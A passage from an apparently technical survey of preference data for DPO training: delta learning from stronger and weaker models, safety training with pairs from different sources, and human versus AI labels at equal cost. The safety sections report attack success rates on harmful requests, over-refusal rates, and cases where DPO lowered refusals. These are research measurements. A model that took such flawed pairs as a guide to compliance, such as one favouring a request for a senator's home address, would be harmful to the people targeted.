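A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose answers to a question differ only in whether they are right. The model being trained (the student) is right 80% of the time, the larger of the two other models 70%, and the smaller 60%. Imitating the larger model would pull the student down towards 70%. By the formula for constructed pairs given earlier, the DPO optimum multiplies the student's odds of being right by the ratio of the larger model's odds to the smaller model's, raised to the power 1/β. If β is 1, the student's odds rise from 4 to 4 × (0.7/0.3)/(0.6/0.4),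 or about 6.2, so it is right 86% of the time. Reversing the labels would instead lower its accuracy to 72%. DPO also amplifies any surface feature that the larger model shows more often than the smaller one, whether or not the feature is useful.

Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. When the two teachers give an example the same label, the training update is zero, so mistakes that they share cancel out. On average, the student moves in the direction of the stronger teacher minus the weaker one. With exact gradients, this initially improves the student if

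$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \, n$$

Here α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines of the angles that the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student make with the true direction. The left side is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers, and n measures how much the rest of the difference between them lines up with the student's errors. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, n is usually small in a space with many dimensions. For the accuracies in the example above and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student. Training also has to stop before the teachers' errors outweigh the gain.

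Models from the same family can differ systematically, for example in answer length, so treating their errors as random is a convenient simplification. More data does not average out the systematic part of the difference.

### Matching Tülu 3 without a judge

The main practical test used Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answer about 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the answers for roughly $10,000, and each pair combined the top-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced all the answers and labels with their own.

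| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The model trained on the best of the low-compute datasets scored about the same as the one trained on the original. That dataset needed no GPT-4o labels, and generating its answers took about 6% of the computation used for the original. The 0.4-point difference between the two models means little, because each was the best of several runs with different random seeds.

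The 3B Qwen model averaged 57.5 on the same benchmarks, so it is fair on average to call its data weak. But it scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the student scored 31.2, so some of the student's gain there could be ordinary learning from a better model. The Llama pair is a cleaner example because the larger model had no advantage on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It scored 75.7 and the student 76.0, yet DPO raised the student to 81.5.

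Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of pairs. Training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, which was no measurable improvement over the size-based labels for these two models.

They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The student's performance improved as the gap in quality between the paired answers grew, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the student, helped less than the gap alone would predict. Once the chosen answers came from a model about as good as the student, better ones made little further difference.

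A positive quality gap between chosen and rejected answers does not guarantee that the student improves. The student got worse when the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected answers came from the 32B or 14B model. In those runs, the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

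### Use in reasoning models

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI soon used the method in a major open release, a later family of models that includes Think, a version that writes out long reasoning before it answers. It reports that further supervised training on reasoning by Qwen 3 32B made the model worse. The developers then built DPO pairs on 200,000 prompts, using answers from Qwen 3 32B as the chosen side and answers from the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected side.

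For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the DPO stage raised 11 of 17 benchmark scores and lowered six. The score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 57.6 to 62.7, and one coding score rose from 67.8 to 75.1. Both instruction-following scores fell slightly (77.9 to 75.9 and 30.0 to 28.3). These figures compare the model before and after DPO, so they can't show whether judged pairs would have worked better. The developers chose size-based pairs partly because there were few open reasoning models to build a varied pool from for a judge. For the Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning, they had more models to choose from and combined size-based pairs with AI-labelled ones, and the gains from the two were complementary.

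*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on reasoning more directly. Pairs with a 7B model's answer as the preferred response and a 3B model's as the rejected one improved an 8B student about as much as pairs of correct and incorrect answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Supervised training on the 7B model's answers alone made the student worse.

A second experiment by Lee and colleagues makes it less clear what the student learns. They sampled maths answers from a single 4B model and made four datasets, one for each combination of right and wrong answers as the chosen and rejected responses. Training on any of the four raised the student's score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Choosing right answers over wrong ones worked best, but choosing wrong answers over right ones also helped. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies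 in the quality of the reasoning. That is plausible, but because scores rose even when wrong answers were preferred to right ones, the student may also be learning something unrelated to the label.

### What else separates the two models

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found much worse results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model in the Olmo series, in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with pairs made of a chosen answer from Qwen 3 4B and a rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B. All six student models did better with the judged data. Their average scores changed by +0.5 to +3.8 points with the judged pairs and by −3.0 to +1.6 points with the Qwen pairs.

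Other pairings did not solve the problem. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points from the judged data but lost an average of 0.1 points across five different pairings. One of these preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B over those from Qwen 3 0.6B, the two models used for Olmo 3 Think, but without long reasoning, and produced a gain of 0.7 points.

Curci and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts. If the larger model shows some surface feature in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller model in a share p_r, then guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

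$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If a feature appears in 90% of the larger model's answers and 30% of the smaller model's, a classifier that sees only that feature can pick out the larger model's answer in 80% of pairs, guessing at random when both answers or neither have it. Adding more prompts does not change the gap between the two models. An average over all prompts can also hide larger gaps in particular subjects, since a feature may appear mostly in a model's maths answers.

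The chosen answer was longer in 81 to 87% of the size-based Qwen and Gemma pairs, compared with 55% of the judged pairs. The OLMo pairs had no such length bias, so Curci and colleagues looked at formatting. They gave a simple classifier 11 features of answers to GSM8K problems, such as bold text and the marks around the final answer. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of the two models' answers. The students also learned to rank the size-based pairs far more accurately than the judged pairs, but training on the size-based pairs improved their benchmark results less.

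Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, helped three of the four students tested. Gains over the starting model rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for one student and from 0.6 to 1.5 for another, but remained well below the gains from judged data. A model that supplied the chosen answer in one pair could supply the rejected answer in another, so its style was a less reliable clue to the label. The evidence for shortcuts is indirect, because Curci and colleagues did not retrain the students with the style differences removed.

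These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, whose pairs also matched the judged preference data for a 7B OLMo 2 model (55.0 against 54.8). Curci and colleagues used smaller OLMo students and did not test the Qwen 2.5 pairing that had worked best. The method may depend heavily on which two models supply the answers.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) used questions with known answers to check labels that always prefer the larger model's answer. The check could not rank most pairs, usually because both answers were wrong. Among the rest, the larger model had the correct answer in 84.5 to 89.1% of pairs on agentic tasks, which involve a series of actions, but in only about 66% on reasoning tasks. In one case, training an 8B student to prefer a 7B ZeroSearch model's answers over a 3B ZeroSearch model's lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3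 points.

Size is also an unreliable guide to which model is stronger when the models come from different families. In tests by Curci and colleagues, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters averaged 45.4, while Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion averaged 36.0, so they had to rank the nine models by benchmark scores instead.

### Chosen quality against rejected quality

Geng and colleagues' threshold implies that improving the chosen answers soon stops helping. A month later, Pan and colleagues trained the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and concluded that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. When they always rejected the worst answer, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen answer went from fourth best to best. When they always chose the best answer, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever answer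 they rejected.

The first comparison also widened the gap between the answers, so Pan and colleagues ran another that held the gap roughly constant. Improving the chosen answers then added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

These findings agree more than they first appear to. Pan and colleagues accept that DPO needs some contrast between the chosen and rejected answers, but say that once it exists, making the rejected answer even worse helps little. Geng and colleagues' results level off in the same way. Some of the remaining difference may come from measurement. Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge picks the winner. On the other three benchmarks in that test, improving the chosen answers added 0.7 to 3.1 points.

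But the quality of the chosen answers can't fully explain how well the student performs. GPT-4o gave Tülu 3's chosen answers an average of 4.44 out of 5 and the 3B Qwen model's 3.98, yet the Qwen pairs led to a higher AlpacaEval score (36.1 against 32.8). The 72B model's answers also made the student worse when the rejected answers were nearly as good.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rejected answer dominates training. In its example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen answer's probability to 1 adds log(1/0.4), or 0.92, to the difference in log-ratios that DPO trains the model to increase. Cutting the rejected answer's probability to 0.001 adds 4.6, and further cuts add more without limit. Training can therefore reduce the loss by suppressing the rejected answer, even if the chosen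 answer also becomes less likely. Cho and colleagues propose a modified loss that limits how much this suppression can reduce the loss.

This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' results, because training away from bad answers could account for most of the model's change even if it hardly matters which bad answers the developer picks.

The two papers also consider different sources of rejected answers. Pan and colleagues found that DPO behaves like supervised training on the chosen answers when the rejected ones come fresh from the model being trained. This follows from the fact that probabilities add up to one. Averaged over a model's own answers, the gradient of the log-probability is

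$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x) = 0$$

If the rejected answers are sampled from the model being trained, the updates away from them cancel out early in training, when all pairs have about the same weight, leaving only the updates towards the chosen answers. The updates away from rejected answers do not cancel if those answers come from a fixed, weaker model. Delta learning needs these updates to correct the model, because imitating the chosen answers alone would make it worse.

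A developer with excellent chosen answers should use them and need not worry much about finding the worst possible rejected answers. If the chosen answers are no better than the student model's own, the result depends almost entirely on whether they differ from the rejected answers in ways that are useful for the student to learn.

### What "stronger" assumes

The evidence for preferring the larger model's answers comes mostly from benchmarks. Larger models in a family tend to score higher on mathematics, coding and factual questions, and DPO on their answers tends to raise those scores. The method assumes that users also prefer the larger model's answers, but no user compared them. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels, but this is only indirect support because Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. A larger model can also be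 worse on a quality that a developer wants, as the 3B Qwen model was easier to prompt into unsafe answers than the 1.5B model.

The assumption that the larger model gives the better answer holds for some of the pairs that Geng and colleagues print, but not for others. In a problem about a pupil who brings 30 cupcakes for the class, the larger model's answer is clearly better because it is correct, while the smaller model forgets to count the two adults. Another prompt asks when humans first settled. The larger model gives a longer and better organised answer, but lists Syria, Lebanon and Israel as the first settlement in Europe. A third prompt asks the model to check an answer and reply "Yes" or "No". The larger model writes "Yes" and adds an explanation. The smaller one writes only "Yes", as the prompt requested, but its answer is labelled as rejected in the training data.

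## Safety training with answers from different models

Pairs made from a stronger and a weaker model can raise benchmark scores, but those benchmarks mostly test mathematics, coding and knowledge. Safety training should make a model refuse harmful requests while it keeps answering harmless ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that safety depended heavily on which models wrote the two answers. Using GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones gave some of the worst results.

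### Seven kinds of pair for the same prompts

Wang and colleagues used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They fine-tuned each on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They then built seven sets of preference pairs for the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, each set in a different way, and ran DPO separately on each.

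In three sets, the rejected answer was the model's own. The chosen answer came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from the dataset, where annotators had preferred it to another answer. In three more sets, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool. The last set kept the dataset's original human-labelled pairs.

To measure safety, Wang and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and the attack success rate is the share rated 5.

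| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Attack success, average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer from the dataset | Model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model's | Model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| Best from six peer models | Worst from the same pool | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| Human-chosen answer from the dataset | Original rejected answer | 25.7% | 4–41% |
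| Best from 11 models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same pool | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14.3% | 1–29% |

The self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models. With only 100 requests, a gap such as 27% versus 30% for one model means little. But the first three sets did at least 29 percentage points worse than the self-generated pairs on every model. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with prompts from HH-RLHF.

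The source of the answers made much less difference when the comparison was repeated with general prompts from UltraFeedback. For each model, the average score on five general benchmarks varied by at most two points. Differences on individual benchmarks were sometimes larger. One Mistral model scored 50% on a truthfulness test after training on GPT-4o pairs and 39% after training on its own. On a broad knowledge test, it scored 37% after training on the GPT-4o pairs and 43% after training on its own.

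A second safety measure, which looks for stock refusal phrases, gives a different ranking, with the 11-model pool best or tied for best on all six models. The GPT-4o ratings are probably more reliable, because a list of stock phrases could easily miss refusals with unusual wording. In one published example, the model trained on its own answers refuses with "This instruction is not appropriate for this platform".

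The study has two larger gaps. It reports no safety results for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether training on the worst pairs made them less safe or just failed to make them safer. Wang and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), even though a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%.

### The case for a shortcut

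Wang and colleagues think that the models trained on mixed pairs learned to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of what made it safe. Their first evidence is the training loss, which starts at log 2 (about 0.69) in DPO. It fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, but declined slowly with self-generated pairs.

A fast drop in the loss limits what the model can learn afterwards, because pairs with a wide margin contribute little to the gradient. The model therefore keeps whatever distinction it learned first. GPT-4o's style is probably easier to learn than what makes a particular answer harmful.

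Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. The classifier scores a text by a weighted sum of its features. On the GPT-4o pairs, its scores clustered near 1 for chosen answers and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more on the self-generated pairs.

They then compared the classifier's loss with attack success across all the models and datasets. The datasets that were easiest to separate tended to produce the least safe models. Models trained on moderately separable data did best, and those trained on data the classifier could hardly separate did somewhat worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels in the hardest-to-separate data carry too little information about safety.

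### What the correlation leaves open

High separability shows that the data contain a simple cue, but not that DPO used the cue or that the cue was irrelevant to safety. A linear classifier would probably also find it easy to separate pairs that each contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, and those pairs would make a good safety dataset. The classifier's score doesn't show whether it is detecting refusals or answers written by GPT-4o. A developer can run the classifier as a routine check before training and inspect the pairs if separability is high.

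The datasets differ in ranking as well as separability. A reward model ranked the self-generated answers, but nobody compared GPT-4o's answers with the model's own. When the reward model also ranked the mixed pools, average attack success was 22 to 28%, and the gap between the GPT-4o pairs and the self-generated pairs shrank by well over half. The ranking may have helped, or authorship may have predicted the label less reliably in the mixed pools, as in the nine-model mix that Curci and colleagues tried.

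A more direct test is to remove a suspected cue and train again. Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 on pairs of human-chosen and self-generated answers. The attack success rate was 51% with the original pairs, 49% after matching the average lengths of the two kinds of answer, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after matching the answers' relevance to the prompt. With 100 requests, none of the changes produced a rate clearly different from 51%. If the model was using a shortcut, it was probably a less obvious one.

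The loss of human judgement could also explain the result for these pairs. The human-chosen answers worked much better when paired with their original rejected answers (25.7%) than with the model's own answers (56.5%), so the chosen text can't be the whole problem. Replacing the rejected answers changed their source, but it also meant that no annotator had compared the answers in the new pairs.

The new labels may often have been wrong. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini classify the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF and found that 82.2% of the chosen ones were unsafe. The annotators had picked the safer of two answers, and often both were harmful. Pairing a harmful chosen answer with the model's own refusal would teach the model to prefer the harmful answer. Nobody has measured how often this happened in *More is Less*. Wrong labels are a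 less likely explanation for the results with GPT-4o pairs, since GPT-4o presumably refused most of the harmful requests.

Kumar and colleagues found a different problem in HH-RLHF, where 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. In one example, the user asks for a senator's home address. The chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected answer is a refusal.

They combined the two datasets and kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, 10,931 of 92,840. They then trained a version of Llama-3-8B that had already had its safeguards removed. Ordinary DPO on the filtered pairs cut its rate of harmful responses on AdvBench from 93.8% to 15.6%, and the trained model refused only 0.1% of harmless requests in a test for over-refusal.

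All of these pairs were off-policy, meaning that the model being trained had written neither answer, so off-policy pairs can teach safety. This fits the shortcut explanation reasonably well, because both answers in each pair came from the same dataset and their source would have been little help in identifying the preferred one. It also fits the simpler explanation that correct labels matter most.

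### Human writing and human judgement

Alpaca language models wrote the human-chosen answers in *More is Less*, and people working with an AI system judged them (*PKU-SafeRLHF*, 2024).

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe the reverse case. They trained a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at the Chinese company Bilibili and compared two ways of making safety pairs. Both used the model's ordinary answer to an unsafe request as the rejected answer, without anyone comparing it with the chosen one. The chosen answer was either a refusal that a person had written in advance or the model's own refusal, produced when a system prompt told it to refuse.

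Training on the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, a loss of abilities it had learned earlier. Li and colleagues report that the self-generated refusals had neither side effect, so they used those. They give no figures for this comparison, so it is hard to know how large the effects were.

They attribute the difference to perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the tokens. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports typical values for safety data measured on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's own safety answers had a perplexity of 1.55, an average token probability of about 65%. Answers that a larger model had helped to create had a perplexity of 7.35, or about 14%. Training has to change the model more to make such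 text likely, and some of those changes may affect unrelated answers.

The example Li and colleagues print suggests a second cause. In it, a user requests help making a computer virus. The human-written refusal contains an apology and an invitation to ask something else, with no mention of viruses, while the self-generated one specifies what is being refused. A generic refusal could answer any prompt, so a model might learn to use it for all of them. A person could also write specific refusals, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of authorship from that of wording.

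Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison using supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. They told each model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the answers that a safety classifier accepted, and trained the model on them. The smallest Qwen model then refused 6.4% of harmless test requests, up from 5.2% before training. When trained instead on ready-made refusals with a fixed line of reasoning, it refused 83.6%. Self-generated data usually gave the best balance of safety and reasoning, but there were exceptions, such as an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that was safer when trained on data made with a larger teacher.

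Training on another model's answers can also make a model safe by Wang and colleagues' measure but much less useful. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) examined a model that reasons about images and text. Training it on an external teacher's answers cut attack success from 58.1% to 2.8% but raised over-refusal from 30.7% to 71.7%.

### When a model's own answers fail

Pan and colleagues also count answers from a recent checkpoint of the model as on-policy. Developers often generate one batch of answers before training starts, as Wang and colleagues did. Preference pairs made from such answers do not guarantee safety.

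Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, obtained nearly the opposite result. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two answers from a model that already refused most such prompts. A judge model labelled refusals as better than other answers, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though the training was meant only to teach refusal.

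For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. If DPO makes both refusals less likely, the lost probability may go to harmful answers. Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect with single words. When they trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply.

The problem was worst when the model's internal representations of the two answers were similar. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict it, so the result doesn't rule out using small, deliberate edits to make pairs. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar representations prevented the drop in refusals, as did training on answers written by a varied set of models and labelled by human raters. In this experiment, mixed sources were safer than the model's own answers.

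The two studies' results may differ because they chose pairs differently. Wang and colleagues took the best and worst of several samples, which makes a real difference in safety between the two answers more likely. Razin and colleagues had only two samples for each prompt, usually of the same kind.

A clear contrast between chosen and rejected answers isn't always enough either. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe a small Brazilian Portuguese model that complied with nearly all harmful requests. They paired the model's own refusals with its own harmful answers. After DPO, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Two attempts with off-policy pairs also failed, but supervised training on refusals eventually worked.

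Their training log suggests why. The average reward of the chosen refusals rose by 0.85, which at a β of 0.1 means they became about 4,900 times more likely. If the model had originally written such a refusal once in a billion answers, it would still do so only once in about 200,000. DPO had succeeded at ranking the two texts it was given, but that success is little evidence of which answer the model will start to write on its own. It also means that near-perfect training accuracy is not limited to pairs from different sources.

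The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes a compromise in which the developers sample several answers from the model, score them with a judge model and pair the best with the worst. For safety prompts, the best answer must score above 3 out of 5 and beat the worst by at least one point. They also discard pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. These rules remove some weak contrasts and the large length differences that a model could learn as a shortcut, but both answers in a pair could still be refusals, for example with scores of 5 and 4.

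## Human and AI labels compared at equal cost

Having a model choose between two answers costs a cent or two, even with dozens of repeated votes, while having a person choose costs more than a dollar. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues asked which kind of preference data improves a model more for the same money.

Earlier comparisons did not match human and AI labels on cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback using equal numbers of labels, and human evaluators rated the resulting models about equally. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison of 14 datasets, the AI-labelled UltraFeedback gave the best average results, but the datasets also differed in their prompts and answers.

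### What a pair costs

Banerjee and colleagues made AI-labelled pairs for two tasks, helpful conversation and summarisation. For conversation, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model played a user with a randomly chosen persona, continued the conversation for up to three turns, and answered the last message twice. For summarisation, it wrote a Reddit-style post and two summaries of it. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, so the preferred answer could not be identified by which model wrote it, as it can be when one answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one.

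A second model, Qwen3-32B, then compared the two answers 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. This produced about 105,000 helpfulness pairs at $0.0102 each and 110,000 summarisation pairs at $0.0194 each. Judging accounted for about 99% of the cost. A single vote matched the majority 91.9% of the time for helpfulness and 88.1% for summarisation, so one vote per pair would have given mostly the same labels for less than a twentieth of the price.

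The price of human labels, $1.30 per pair, is estimated from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 attempts to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. Comparing two long answers is a different task and may well cost more. Banerjee and colleagues redrew their results with prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and their conclusions did not change.

They took the human preferences from existing datasets, which record quite different things:

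| Dataset | What it compares | Where the label comes from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (Nvidia) | Answers from AI assistants | Annotators who followed written guidelines | 18,000 |
| HH (Anthropic) | Answers from AI assistants | Crowdworkers | 45,000 |
| TL;DR (OpenAI) | Summaries of Reddit posts | Annotators | 93,000 |
| SHP (Stanford) | Reddit comments on the same post | Reddit scores | 385,000 |

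SHP infers preferences from comment scores, without anyone comparing the two comments in a pair. A comment counts as preferred if it scored higher than one posted earlier, which had more time to collect votes.

Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on the data each budget would buy. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers, then applied DPO. To produce a win rate, an AI judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared each model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers that people had preferred.

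### What each budget bought

AI-labelled data improved all three models, and most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars spent for helpfulness and the first $100 for summarisation. Win rates then levelled off or fell. At $1,000, the largest AI budget, Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that extra pairs from one small generator and one judge add little information, and that too much training on them does harm.

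HelpSteer3 improved the models more slowly. A budget of $100 to $1,000 buys only 76 to 769 human comparisons, and models trained on so few stayed close to their starting point. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 comparisons, HelpSteer3 overtook the best AI-labelled result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

Human summarisation data did not catch up at any budget. Llama's best win rate was 59% with TL;DR and 72% with AI-labelled pairs. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training, and small amounts of TL;DR data made it worse:

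| TL;DR pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

SHP was the weakest source for helpfulness. All three models trained on it ended up less helpful than their untrained versions, even though Banerjee and colleagues used only four question-and-answer forums, kept one pair per post, and required one score to be more than twice the other. Reddit scores depend on humor and visibility as well as helpfulness, and the supervised stage taught the models to write like forum commenters. The paper is inconsistent about HH. Its main text ranks HH between HelpSteer3 and SHP as training data, but an appendix lists it only as a test set and a template for the synthetic conversations.

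Mixing human and AI data almost always did worse than using the better source alone. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between the two, spending 95 to 99% on human data. AI pairs are so cheap that spending 90% on human data would still buy about 14 AI pairs for every human pair, while spending 99% buys 1.3. With these mixtures, Llama's summarisation win rate was 52 to 56%, below its best result with either source alone. The experiments simply pooled the two sources, so they don't rule out using a small human sample to correct AI labels.

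### Price and value per pair

The 10,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer3 cost $13,000, while about the same number of AI-labelled pairs cost $100. For two of the three models, the human comparisons gave a better result than any number of AI-labelled pairs up to about 98,000. Human helpfulness data was therefore expensive, but probably more useful per pair.

The models made most of their summarisation gains with the first 10,000 or so AI-labelled pairs, which cost $194. Qwen did worse with 12,000 human-labelled pairs than with those, so the human data was worse per pair, and price does not explain the results.

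Neither comparison isolates the effect of the labels, because the human and AI datasets also contain different prompts and answers. TL;DR's summaries date from 2020 and were written by people and models of that period. The supervised stage trained the new models to imitate those summaries, which may explain much of the gap. A cleaner test would have people and Qwen label the same pairs.

The helpfulness test also gave the AI-labelled data an advantage. The test prompts came from HH, and the synthetic conversations followed an HH example and matched HH's typical length of about 180 tokens, whereas HelpSteer3 examples average 1,052 tokens. The human data lost on summarisation even though it had the corresponding advantage there, since both its training examples and the test examples came from TL;DR.

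### An AI judge scored the outcome

If AI judges share preferences that people don't, a model trained on one judge's labels may score better with another AI judge than with human readers. Banerjee and colleagues reduced this risk by using models from different companies to label the training data and score the results. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so using different companies' models protects only partly against this risk.

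The test judge's instructions may also have affected the summarisation results. The judge had to put format and conciseness first, and consider coverage and accuracy only when both summaries passed. Models trained on AI labels wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on TL;DR. Banerjee and colleagues cite the shorter outputs as evidence that a bias towards long answers does not explain the AI data's success. That is reasonable for helpfulness, where the outputs were also shorter. For summarisation, though, the instructions favoured shorter summaries, so brevity could have helped the AI-trained models. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on mixed data wrote the shortest summaries, at 37 tokens, and did worse.

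To check the judge, two of the paper's authors labelled 50 of its comparisons for each task. For each task, a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, also labelled 2,048 comparisons for each of five trained models.

| Raters compared | Helpfulness: agreement (κ) | Summarisation: agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| The two authors | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| First author and gpt-oss-20b | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
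| Second author and gpt-oss-20b | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.8-27B | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects the agreement rate for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater chooses each verdict. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two AI judges agreed on 84% of helpfulness comparisons but had a κ of only 0.44, presumably because both usually favoured the trained model. Two raters who independently favoured it 83% of the time would agree on 72% of comparisons by chance.

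The judge agreed with each author about as often as the authors agreed with each other, so its verdicts carry some information. But with only 50 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the authors' 60% agreement on summaries runs from about 46% to 72%, which includes chance-level agreement. Both authors also worked from the judge's instructions, including the rule about conciseness, so their labels don't show what an ordinary reader would prefer.

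The check is also too small to detect a bias towards models trained on AI labels. Suppose 25 of the 50 helpfulness comparisons involved such models, and the judge wrongly favoured them in one in ten of those. That would add two or three errors to the 12 to 14 disagreements between the judge and each author, too few to notice. A better check would measure the judge's errors separately for models trained on human labels and models trained on AI labels, with a few hundred comparisons for each.

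A ten-point bias would matter little for helpfulness at low budgets, where models trained on HelpSteer3 had hardly improved. But it could account for most of Llama's 13-point gap on summarisation.

### Order, length and the judge's own style

AI judges often favour an answer because of its position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how far 21 judges' rates of choosing the first answer differed from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Consistent verdicts do not rule out this bias, since two judges, including Qwen 3 8B, had a bias above ten points even though they gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again.

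Banerjee and colleagues randomised the order of the answers, which turns this bias into noise that repeated votes can average out. Their judge agreed with its own majority vote 88 to 92% of the time, which is some evidence that order had little effect. A judge that always picked the first answer would do so only about 57% of the time over 32 randomly ordered votes. This consistency doesn't rule out a bias towards length, however, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would agree with its own majority 100% of the time.

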